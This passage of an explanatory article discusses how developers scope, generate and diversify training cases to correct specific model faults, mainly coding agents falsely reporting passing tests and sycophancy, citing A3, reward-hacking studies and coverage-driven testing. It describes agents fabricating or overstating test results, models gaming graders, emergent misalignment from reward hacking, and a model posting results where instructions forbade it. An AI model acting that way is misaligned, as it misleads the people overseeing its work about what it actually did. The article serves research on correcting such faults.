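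Across five models, ProbeLLM left between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures outside every group. It also handles only questions with checkable answers, which is a smaller problem for test reports than for something like flattery.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

"Claims that tests passed when it ran no tests" is a very narrow description of the coding agent's fault, though a program can check it against the command log. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. Only 13 (3.8%) misstated what the agent had done or when, the category that would include made-up test runs. Another 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check, and 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The sample leaves out made-up test runs that no user noticed, so 3.8% may be too low. Even so, correcting only made-up test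 runs would leave most of the false reports that users complained about.

In one of these cases, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change the user was waiting for) was still out of date. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line and reported "All clean", although that line can also appear when the checker has found errors. The narrow description covers neither case. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents, found six unsupported reports among its creation tasks. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. An agent trained against the narrow description could learn to run the tests once, edit the code again, and write the same confident message as before.

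The opposite error is to describe the fault as "reports that the work is done despite evidence of failure". *Truthgate* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B small Python repositories in which one test contradicted the others, so no honest fix could pass them all. In one version of the experiment, a rule that looked only at the agent's actions marked 9 of 12 runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report. Training against that rule would have punished honest reports. A developer might still object to the edits, which the instructions in that version did not forbid, but that is a different fault.

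An even broader description would cover any claim that the agent had not directly confirmed. Yang and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a particular file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. Human annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and creating the file is a normal effect of the command. An agent corrected using this broader description would probably check or hedge every routine step.

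The failure is better described as the agent reporting a result that its records contradict or do not support, without disclosing the problem. This covers the cases of the wrong repository and the code that never ran in its final form. It excludes disclosed edits and ordinary side effects, which become contrast cases.

An overly broad correction for sycophancy can make a model less responsive to evidence that it is wrong. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguished between a model changing its answer because a user merely insists it is wrong and changing it because of real evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own wrong answers less often when shown evidence. That rate fell by 53.7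 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 when the user presented it as a personal opinion.

Adding cases in which the model should change its mind fixed most of this. With both kinds of case, the model gave in 26.4 points less often on the same dataset, and its use of evidence improved slightly. But for Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave in to begin with, training on both kinds failed to improve both behaviours on three of the four datasets. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a similar problem after supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy, with models accepting only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' valid corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) recommends measuring warranted changes of mind alongside sycophancy, since a lower sycophancy score could just mean that the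 model changes its answers less.

A familiar name like "sycophancy" can also cover several faults. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) changed the internal activity of Qwen3-30B as it produced answers. They could raise either its agreement with false claims or its praise of the user while barely affecting the other. A correction built only from cases of false agreement might therefore leave the flattery in place. The researchers could also separate false agreement from agreement with true claims, which seems to conflict with the trade-off that Ma and colleagues found. But in Vennemeyer and Duong's experiment the model could already answer correctly, whereas in Ma's it had to give up a wrong answer, which may be harder to separate from giving in.

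### How A3 searches for the scope

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes the Automated Alignment Agent, a system developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour, searches for the class the example belongs to, and fine-tunes the model to remove the fault. The published code (safety-research, *A3*) includes a sample configuration for sycophancy. In it, the model correctly answers that 2+2 is 4, but when the user suggests 5 and asks whether it is sure, the model apologises and agrees.

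A3 first prompts a model to break this failure down and propose a *hypothesis* about what triggered it. A hypothesis is a category of queries that should trigger the failure, such as "the user rejects a correct answer to a simple sum". Each later hypothesis differs from an existing one by at most two changes in topic or structure. One change might replace the sum with a historical date, and another might have the user claim to be an expert.

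For each hypothesis, A3 uses Bloom, Anthropic's tool for generating tests, to write 20 "harmful" queries. A query counts as harmful if it is meant to trigger the fault, even if its subject is simple arithmetic. A3 then replaces the harmful element in these queries to make 20 "benign" ones for contrast. In the benign queries for sycophancy, the user correctly objects to a wrong first answer from the model, so the model should agree.

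The target model answers all 40 queries, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores the answers. The judge's prompt includes whether the query is harmful and what a good response would look like. This should make the judge more accurate, but if A3 has mislabelled a query, the judge will probably repeat the mistake. A3 records the failure rate and the false-positive rate for the hypothesis, and uses them, along with all the earlier hypotheses and sample queries, to propose the next hypothesis. For each fault, Zhang and colleagues ran ten iterations of five or six hypotheses, for a total of 50–60 hypotheses and 2,000–2,400 queries.

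The invented results below show how the same search might work for the coding agent. The only test or deployment results available are those in the table.

| Hypothesis | Change | False reports in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| H0: slow test suite, impatient user | From the transcript | 11 |
| H1: fast suite that finishes, impatient user | One change from H0 | 0 |
| H2: slow suite, patient user | One change from H0 | 10 |
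| H3: missing test runner, patient user | One change from H2 | 14 |
| H4: missing deployment tool, patient user | One change from H3 | 12 |

The user's impatience seems to make little difference. The agent makes up a result when it can't get one, and H4 suggests that this isn't limited to tests. Because the hypotheses differ by only one change, the developer can see the effect of each. If H4 had also changed the programming language, the user and the length of the task, its 12 failures would have been much harder to interpret.

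Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate. If the agent's true failure rate in some situation were 10%, it would still pass all 20 attempts about 12% of the time. The difference between 10 and 14 failures could also easily be chance. Twenty attempts are enough to choose where to search next, but a hypothesis with no failures is worth testing further before the developer excludes it from the scope.

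Small steps also keep the search close to the original example. ProbeLLM divides its effort between variations on known failures and new topics unlike anything it has tried. On Llama-3.1-8B it found 19 groups of failures, while existing benchmarks yielded 4. ProbeLLM is meant to find as many kinds of weakness as possible, whereas a correction targets only one, so A3's smaller steps are reasonable. A developer could still test a few hypotheses far from the original example to see whether the failure is broader than it looks.

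### Splitting the test data by hypothesis

After the search, A3 divides its data into about 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) set. The training and validation sets contain different queries from the same hypotheses. The OOD set contains only hypotheses that A3 keeps out of training, such as the most complicated ones or those least like the rest.

Suppose the developer wrote 20 cases with a missing test runner, trained on 14 of them and tested on the other 6. All 20 might print the same "command not found" error. The agent could learn to admit failure whenever it saw those words, pass all six test cases, and still make up results when a suite was slow. If the developer kept every missing-runner case out of training and the agent still passed them, that would be much better evidence that it had learned to report honestly.

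Other researchers split their data in the same way. *RXSynth* (2026) generates synthetic Java bugs from real ones and warns that a synthetic bug can inherit the structure, wording or style of its source without being a near-copy. So when it tests a model on a real bug, it leaves everything generated from that bug out of the model's training data. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, has 360 "trap families" of nine variants each and keeps all the variants in a family on the same side of the split.

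*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how misleading the usual split can be for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher when examples from all 18 datasets appeared in both training and testing than when a whole dataset was held out. Those datasets came from different sources and probably differed from one another more than A3's hypotheses do, so the gap may be smaller for a correction.

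A3's OOD set is still a fairly weak test of generalisation, because its hypotheses come from the same original example and the same generator writes the queries. It is also small, since 10% of 50–60 hypotheses would give only 100–120 harmful queries. Tests built by other people are therefore an important addition.

### The fine-tuning agent and the Qwen results

A3 trains by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. It generates a good answer to each training query and fine-tunes a low-rank adapter on these answers. It also mixes in replay data, the model's earlier answers to ordinary requests.

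A second agent runs this training over 30 rounds. In each round, it chooses the adapter's size, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the share of replay data and the weight of each hypothesis. It can adjust these settings based on the results of all previous rounds. For example, if the model still gives in to users who claim to be experts, the agent can give more weight to the hypothesis that covers this failure. If the model starts rejecting valid corrections, the agent can add more benign queries. The targets are a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, with as few false positives as possible.

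The best validation result from 30 rounds will look slightly too good, because some of its lead will be luck. The OOD set is a fairer check because A3 doesn't use it to choose the settings.

Zhang and colleagues tried A3 on three faults: sycophancy, political bias and nested jailbreaks. Nested jailbreaks combine several simple tricks in one prompt to get harmful content out of a model. Most of the experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and a shorter test on Llama-3.1-8B gave weaker results. The Qwen models scored as follows on tests that others had built.

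| Test | Original model | After the sycophancy correction | After the political correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | – | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning | 52.9% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.5% | 33.5% | 31.2% |

The gains on the two outside tests are much larger than the reported margins of error of about 2.5 points. However, those margins are too wide to confirm that the model met the target for general ability. A measured loss of half a point on MMLU-Pro is consistent with no loss or with a loss of two points.

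On A3's own OOD set for sycophancy, the corrected model failed in 5.3% of cases and had a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The failure rate narrowly misses the 5% target, but the set is so small that the difference is less than one query. The 42% on the outside test is more worrying. The two tests use different questions and may differ in difficulty, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who looked only at the 5.3% would conclude that the fault was nearly gone, when the model was still sycophantic on a large share of the outside test's questions. The most likely explanation is that A3's hypotheses covered only part of what the outside test measures.

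Changing the weights worked much better than putting examples in the prompt. In the *in-context* version of A3, an agent chooses 20 example conversations for the prompt without changing the weights. That version failed in 35% of cases on the same OOD set, with a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

For nested jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues also compared A3 with a simpler, non-adaptive method. It generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst responses, rewrote those responses and fine-tuned the model on them. The resulting model failed in 19% of validation cases and 12.7% of OOD cases, missing the 5% target on both. Zhang and colleagues attribute A3's advantage to its adaptive search and its reweighting of the data. The simpler method lacked both, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The OOD set wasn't necessarily harder than the validation set,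 since this model failed less often on it.

They also fine-tuned Qwen on an existing set of sycophancy data, which made the model worse on both A3's tests and an outside test. They conclude that A3's data are more comprehensive. This is plausible, but they used the training settings that had worked best for A3's data, which put the older data at a disadvantage.

These results are only indirect evidence for targeted reinforcement learning, and they come from models far smaller than those deployed to millions of users. But the search doesn't depend on the training method. For reinforcement learning, the developer could turn each hypothesis into a set of synthetic environments and start with those where the model succeeds only some of the time, since it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward.

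### Causes that the prompt does not show

A hypothesis in A3 describes a category of queries, so the search can identify which queries trigger a fault without identifying the cause. With ChatGPT's goblins, varying the prompt would probably have pointed to the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's instructions for that personality called for "playful use of language", so a developer might reasonably have blamed that wording and missed the faulty reward, which they could not have found from prompts and answers alone.

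The goblin case also shows how hard it is to set the scope from examples alone. A list containing only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the unwanted mentions of pigeons, while a ban on all creatures would have blocked legitimate mentions of frogs.

Two models can also fail on the same prompts for different reasons. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that one model may agree with users to win approval and another to avoid conflict, and that the same remedy may not work for both. If so, a correction could succeed on the prompts the developer tried and fail elsewhere, because it changed the answers without fixing the cause. Testing on held-out hypotheses gives some protection against this if the causes lead to different behaviour somewhere in the held-out set.

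Sometimes the software around the model causes the failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) sorted more than 3,100 failed agent runs and attributed 27.5% of the failures to limits in the agent's design, a group that includes memory constraints, forgetting and false assumptions. If a coding agent's software deletes old test output to save space, the agent may misreport a result it can no longer see. Retraining could teach the agent to admit that it can't see the result, but keeping the output would let it give the right answer.

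### Failures that develop over long tasks

A3's queries are short conversations, so they cannot expose faults that appear only after an agent has been working for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed several kinds of unwanted behaviour that appeared once employees began using the model. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it followed a benchmark's general instructions and published them on GitHub. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as rollouts grew longer, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

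In a long agent run, the fault people notice may also be the result of an earlier one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed it.

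Suppose the coding agent runs the tests at step 30, edits the code at step 70, and reports at step 90 that everything passes. The report is false, but the agent may have gone wrong at step 70, when it failed to register that the earlier result no longer applied. If the developer tests hypotheses by varying only the final request for a report, they will miss an error at step 70.

Finding the original mistake automatically is still difficult. The best of the six large models that Rahman and colleagues tried as judges found the first mistake in only 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained for the task did better. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method identified the exact step in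 13.2% of runs, and their new method did so in 24.1%. Two people who independently annotated the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

A developer can make more progress by reading a sample of long failures closely before proposing any hypotheses, or by counting the kinds of wrong step in them, as Tian and colleagues did for command-line tasks. The developer can then test hypotheses by varying what happened in the middle of the run, such as whether the agent edited the code after its last test. At two hours per attempt, 2,000 attempts would take 4,000 hours of agent time. Starting new attempts partway through a recorded run, just after the late edit, would avoid most of that time while keeping the history that led to the false report.

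## Making the cases varied enough

Once the developer has described the failure and its scope, a language model can write a thousand cases overnight. But if it gets the same request each time, it may produce only a dozen distinct situations, repeated with small changes such as different file names. For the coding agent, hundreds of the cases might involve a small Python repository with a missing test runner and a polite user who has a demo that afternoon. An agent trained on those could learn to be honest only in that situation.

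The model's attempts during training can also become repetitive. *PRISM* (2026) points out that once a model's rollouts all become variants of one solution, the reward gives feedback only on that solution, and improvement stalls.

### How much language models repeat themselves

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. With min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61.2% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8. Paraphrasing the request didn't prevent word-for-word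 overlaps, so rewording the instructions to a case generator may add little variety.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always be somewhat similar. They compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request and found a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, with 20–32% of pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this baseline similarity. Human answers to the same requests would show how much of that repetition is specific to models, but nobody has collected them yet.

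Models tend to return to the same favourite ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The others included dozens of rarer comparisons. This matters for the remedy because it shows that the models can produce alternatives, though they seldom do so by default.

### Causes, and what better prompts can do

Some of the repetition comes from training on human preferences. People who rate answers tend to favour familiar, typical text (*typicality bias*), and training on their ratings makes typical answers even more likely. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews work that points to this stage of training, including a study in which between 40% and 79% of the questions in a standard set drew answers that all meant the same thing after such training. Other repetition comes directly from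 the examples a model learned from. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

*The One-Word Census* (2026), which collected one-word answers from 105 models, found that asking a model for something unusual mostly produces the most common unusual answer. A developer who asks the generator for "an unusual reason why the tests can't run" may therefore get the same reason again and again.

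*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more specific technique, *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), in which the user asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability, and then draws from that list. For the coding agent, the developer might ask for five reasons why a test result is unavailable, with the probability of each. This needs no training, and the model can avoid repeating itself because its earlier answers are in its context.

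The probabilities may not add much, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the gap was only about three points. The benefit may well come from asking for a list. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, 26 of the 37 comparisons for time never appeared in an answer that offered just one metaphor.

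Using several generator models should also help. *The One-Word Census* found that most of the variety it measured was between models. Jiang and colleagues took average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers as evidence of homogeneity, but the lower end of that range is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. *The One-Word Census* also found that the degree of repetition differed between releases, so it is worth measuring a few generators before choosing any.

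### Choosing the combinations

Better prompts still leave the model to decide what varies. It is more reliable for the developer to decide that and leave only the details to the model. The developer starts by listing the main ways in which real cases differ. For the coding agent, the list might look like this:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Task | Bug fix, new feature, code clean-up, data analysis, deployment |
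| Tool | Works normally, missing, too slow, output cut short, tests only a stand-in |
| User pressure | None, in a hurry, expects success, client waiting, angry about an earlier failure |
| Length | About 5, 20, 50, 100 or 200 steps |
| Programming language | Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, Rust |
| Stage of work | First progress report, after a failed fix, after a late edit, handover, final report |

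A short program then picks one value from each row. It might choose a deployment in Rust with a missing tool, a waiting client, about 50 steps and a handover report. The generator writes a repository, a user and a set of files that match these values. It can no longer make every task a Python bug fix, though it may still give every user the same name.

Six dimensions of 5 values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At 16 rollouts per case, going through them once would take 250,000 rollouts, some of them 200 steps long. Covering every *pair* of values takes far fewer rollouts. The 6 dimensions form 15 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 375.

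Each case covers 15 of these pairs, so 25 cases are enough if no pair occurs twice. This can be done by numbering the values in each row from 0 to 4 and making one case for each combination of values *a* and *b* in the first two dimensions. The values for the other four dimensions are the remainders when *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b* are divided by 5. For example, if *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the case is 2, 3, 0, 3, 1, 4. Any two of the six numbers determine *a* and *b*, and therefore the whole case, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one of the 25 cases.

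Pairs matter because a fault may appear only when two conditions occur together. Suppose the agent admits when the test runner is missing in short tasks, and handles long tasks well when the runner works, but makes up results when the runner is missing at the end of a long task. A developer who started from a short task with a working runner and changed one thing at a time would never find this fault. The 25 cases are certain to include the combination, though one case is weak evidence of how often the agent fails there.

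If the fault needs three conditions together, the 25 cases have only a 20% chance of including the right combination, so it makes sense to use pairwise coverage for a first scan and a larger set of cases for training. A thousand cases drawn at random would contain each pair about 40 times and miss, on average, about one of the 2,500 triples. A hundred random cases would miss about six of the 375 pairs, which the developer could add by hand.

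Some combinations are also impossible in real tasks. A five-step task, for example, is too short to include a failed fix, a late edit and a handover. The simple arithmetic therefore no longer holds, and the developer would probably draw cases at random, discard the impossible ones and then add cases to fill any remaining gaps.

### Finding and filling the gaps

Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving cars have the same problem. They can't, for example, test a car in every combination of weather, road and driver. Instead they use *coverage-driven verification*, in which they list the situations that matter, generate random tests, record which situations the tests reached, and aim the next tests at the ones they missed. The Foretellix CTO Blog, written by an engineer who spent years introducing the method in the car industry, proposes using it to train and test AI models for alignment.

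The blog divides the map into buckets. Each bucket combines a value from each of two dimensions, and everything else varies at random. For each bucket, the developer records what share of the planned tests has been run and how often the model failed. In the blog's example, an AI chief executive tempted by profit fails in 0.5% of tests, and an AI researcher tempted by reputation fails in 5.2%. But only 23% of the planned tests of the chief executive have been run, compared with 95% for the researcher. Someone who looked only at the failure rates would pass the chief executive first, even though there is less evidence about it.

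The developer should check what each case contains as well as what the generator was asked to write. A generator asked for a patient user may write one who demands an answer by noon, and one asked for a missing test runner may include a runner that works. A program can check the runner by trying to start it, and a judge can classify the user's tone. If the developer counted only the requests, the cases could seem to cover every type of user even if none of the users were patient.

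A map also shows gaps only along the dimensions someone thought to list. If the agent makes up results mainly when another agent gives it the task, the table above would not show this problem, because all its tasks come from human users. Real failures that fit no bucket are the best source of new dimensions, so the developer should keep sorting complaints into the map after release.

The blog acknowledges that this is an argument by analogy, with no experimental support yet. It also says that coverage works better for accidents than for attacks, because an average failure rate means little when an adversary can choose the worst case every time. The method should therefore work better on false test reports than on the nested jailbreaks that A3 tried to correct. Long tasks are also harder to cover, because the number of possible states grows with every step.

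### Removing near-duplicates and counting what is left

The usual way to remove near-duplicates is to compare embeddings and delete one of any two cases whose similarity passes a threshold. However, at a threshold of 0.8, this method would have treated 20–32% of Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs as duplicates even though the ideas were different. The developer should set the threshold using pairs that people have judged to be the same or different.

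Two cases in a correction set can share nearly every word and still teach different things. For example, if they differ only in whether the test runner starts, the model should report something different in each. A filter that compares only wording would delete one of them and keep ten cases that describe the same missing runner in different words. It is safer to compare cases within a bucket than across the whole set, and to keep both cases when their right answers differ.

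After that, the developer can estimate how many distinct cases remain. The *Vendi score*, devised by Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng, gives an effective number of distinct items. For *n* cases, make an *n*-by-*n* table of similarities, with 1 wherever a case meets itself. Divide every entry by *n* and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. These are never negative for a valid similarity measure, and they add up to 1. Roughly, each is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is

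Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where any eigenvalue of zero contributes nothing.

Suppose two of three cases describe a missing test runner in different words and have a similarity of 1, while the third is about a slow test suite and has a similarity of 0 to both. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the sum is 0.637, and the score is 1.89. The score is slightly below 2 because one kind of case is twice as common as the other. It would be 3 if all three cases were entirely different and 1 if they were identical.

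If every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the cases fall into clear groups, the formula depends only on each group's share of the set. Schaeffer and colleagues used this simpler version for the metaphors about time. Their 750 answers had an effective number of 6.23 metaphors, but the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor had an effective number of only 1.86.

The full score depends heavily on the similarity measure. If every pair among a thousand cases had a similarity of 0.8, the score would be about 6.6. At 0.7, roughly the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, it would be about 15. A score of twelve could therefore mean that the generator wrote the same twelve cases over and over, or that it wrote a thousand different ones in a similar style. The score is more useful for comparing sets, such as those from two generators given the same plan, or the synthetic set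 and an equal number of real failures.

A high Vendi score doesn't mean that the variety is useful. Changing the users' names and the subject of every repository would raise the score, even if the test runner were missing in every case. The map of combinations is a better guide to what the agent will learn, while the Vendi score helps check whether the generator kept repeating similar details.

### When a whole context is missing

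*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) provides the most direct evidence that coverage matters. In this Anthropic experiment, learning to cheat made a model more broadly misaligned, and safety training then worked in chat but not in programming. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers told the model about the cheats, either in its instructions or by training it on synthetic documents that described them.

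Safety training on ordinary chat prompts left the misalignment in place in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and acts over several steps. Safety training on more varied prompts was effective. The first training set covered only one value, chat, on the map's session-type dimension. Adding more chat prompts would have increased the number of cases, and perhaps the Vendi score, without covering agentic sessions.

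The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to reproduce the first half of this experiment with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. In one version, they trained each model on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about three cheats, then on programming problems where the cheats worked. As a control, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled.

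Both Olmo models learned to cheat from the documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The wider misalignment was less consistent. The worst run, with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, had an overall misalignment rate of 12.8%, largely because of a 65% rate on one test, "Frame Colleague". However, its control had also drifted towards misalignment, so the increase was not clearly significant. The larger Olmo model had lower rates, 6.3% and 5.7% in two runs, but its increase over the control was significant. With the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen.

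So learning to cheat can make a model misaligned more broadly, but this depends on the model and the training. The reproduction had no safety training after the reinforcement learning, so it did not test the finding that matters most for a correction, which is that training in one context left the fault in another. The evidence for that finding still comes only from Anthropic's own models.

A developer does not have to cover every context. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits also improved behaviour in domains outside the training. But nobody can tell in advance which contexts a correction will reach, so the easiest protection is to include at least a few cases from each major context. For the coding agent, these might include a chat in which a user pastes in a log and asks whether the tests passed, a long session in an editor,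 and a task that another agent assigned.

### Variety can also favour reward-seeking

A model in training might learn to work out what the grader wants and supply it, rather than learn to do the task, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes this more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and variety may be one of those pressures.

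The post uses a simple mathematical model to show why. Suppose that a share *p* of rollouts are reward-seeking and earn an average reward of *S*, while the rest rely on habits specific to the environment and earn *L*. The average reward is *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Training that increases this average pushes *p* up whenever *S* is greater than *L*, with a force proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*S* − *L*). If *p* is tiny, the push is tiny too, and the local habits may improve enough to raise *L* to *S* before reward-seeking spreads.

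Suppose the developer can run 10,000 rollouts, and local habits don't transfer between environments. Each local habit gets 1,000 rollouts of practice if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that transfers to every environment can be reinforced by all 10,000 rollouts in both cases. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking prevailed over local habits once there were enough environments, and it needed more environments when it was rarer at the start. The simulations assume that reward-seeking earns more reward on average than local habits and transfers between environments at least as well as they do.

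The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more. But vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. Neither experiment varied the number of environments, so neither directly tests the hypothesis about variety.

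This is a poor reason to go back to narrow cases, because variety also favours honest reporting, which works in every environment, over shortcuts such as admitting failure only when the words "command not found" appear. Variety removes the shortcuts, but it doesn't determine whether training produces an agent that reports what its records support or one that reports whatever the grader seems to reward. The two behave identically in training as long as the grader rewards honesty, but in real use the second may see no sign of a grader and go back to making up results.

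A developer who adds variety should therefore take more care over the reward as well. If the judge accepts confident reports in every environment even when no test was run, exploiting the judge becomes another strategy that works everywhere. Checking the claims against the command log prevents much of this. Varying the signs of grading also helps, so that some cases mention a score or a reviewer and others look like ordinary work, with the same reward for honesty in both.

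The risk also depends on how often the deployed model already reasons about its grader. If it almost never does, a short correction on a few hundred environments seems unlikely to change that. The risk is greater for a model like the one Anthropic found writing notes to "the reviewer", because training can reinforce a strategy the model already uses. The developer can check a sample of rollouts for such reasoning before the correction and again partway through, and stop if it is becoming more common.

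## Designing variations that teach the right distinction

A map of combinations determines which situations the training set covers. The developer can then create more cases by *augmentation*, which means changing an existing case according to a rule. For each change, the developer has to know whether the right answer stays the same. If the agent in the original case should say that it could not run the tests, renaming some files doesn't change that answer. Repairing the test runner does, because the agent should then run the tests and report the results.

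### Changes that keep the right answer and changes that alter it

A training set needs to vary both how the task is presented and whether the test runner works, because each kind of variation prevents a different mistake. Rewording the request or switching the programming language keeps the agent from tying honesty to one wording or one language. But if the test runner is missing in every variation, the agent could pass them all by always writing "I could not run the tests". That sentence is false in cases where the runner works, so including them means the agent has to look at what actually happened.

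*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tested this on an older kind of task, deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. People made small edits to one of the two sentences so that the right answer changed. A model trained on 8,300 original pairs got 77.8% of ordinary test pairs right, but only 55.4% of edited ones. A training set of the same size that included edited pairs raised accuracy on edited pairs to 67.1%, above the 64.3% from training on 500,000 originals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 73.5%, which is a reason to add edited cases without removing ordinary ones.

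Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested the two kinds together on models that score answers. They had a language model improve or worsen one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and trained the scoring model to prefer the better version. They also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question, making both useless, and trained the model to score them as a tie, which discourages it from favouring, say, the longer answer. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on a standard test rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, and every version that included ties did better than one trained without them. Because the experiment used scoring models, it applies most directly to the judge in a correction, but the same reasoning holds for the agent.

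The table shows six variations of one case. In the original, the agent fixes a date-parsing bug in a Python project, but the test runner is missing. The agent should report the fix and say that it could not run the tests.

| Variation | Right answer | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
| The user words the request differently, and the files have new names | Same | The fix is in place, but the tests did not run because the runner is missing |
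| The project is in Java, and the user writes in Spanish | Same | The same, in Spanish |
| The runner works, and all 48 tests pass | Different (contrast case) | All 48 tests pass, with no apology or extra hedging |
| The runner works, but its output stops before the results | Different | The tests ran but the result is unknown, unless a second run shows it |
| All 48 tests pass, and the user then asks for one more edit | Different | The tests passed before the last edit, unless the agent runs them again |
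| The runner is missing, but a build server tests the final code and returns 48 passes | Different (contrast case) | The build server's tests passed |

The last row prevents the agent from learning to report a pass only when it ran the tests itself. That rule would fit all the other rows, but it would make the agent withhold passing results that its records support.

The variations should also include several kinds of change that alter the right answer. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why edited examples sometimes help less than expected. If several features determine the right answer and the edits change only a few of them, the trained model can neglect the rest. For example, if repairing the runner were the only change that altered the answer, the agent might learn to check whether the runner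 starts but ignore edits made after the tests.

Scoring the variations as a group makes such gaps easier to see. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) counts a model as consistent only if it gets every case in a closely related group right. An agent that always says it could not run the tests would be right on three cases out of seven, the original and the first two variations, but it would never pass a whole group.

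### What a mislabelled variation teaches

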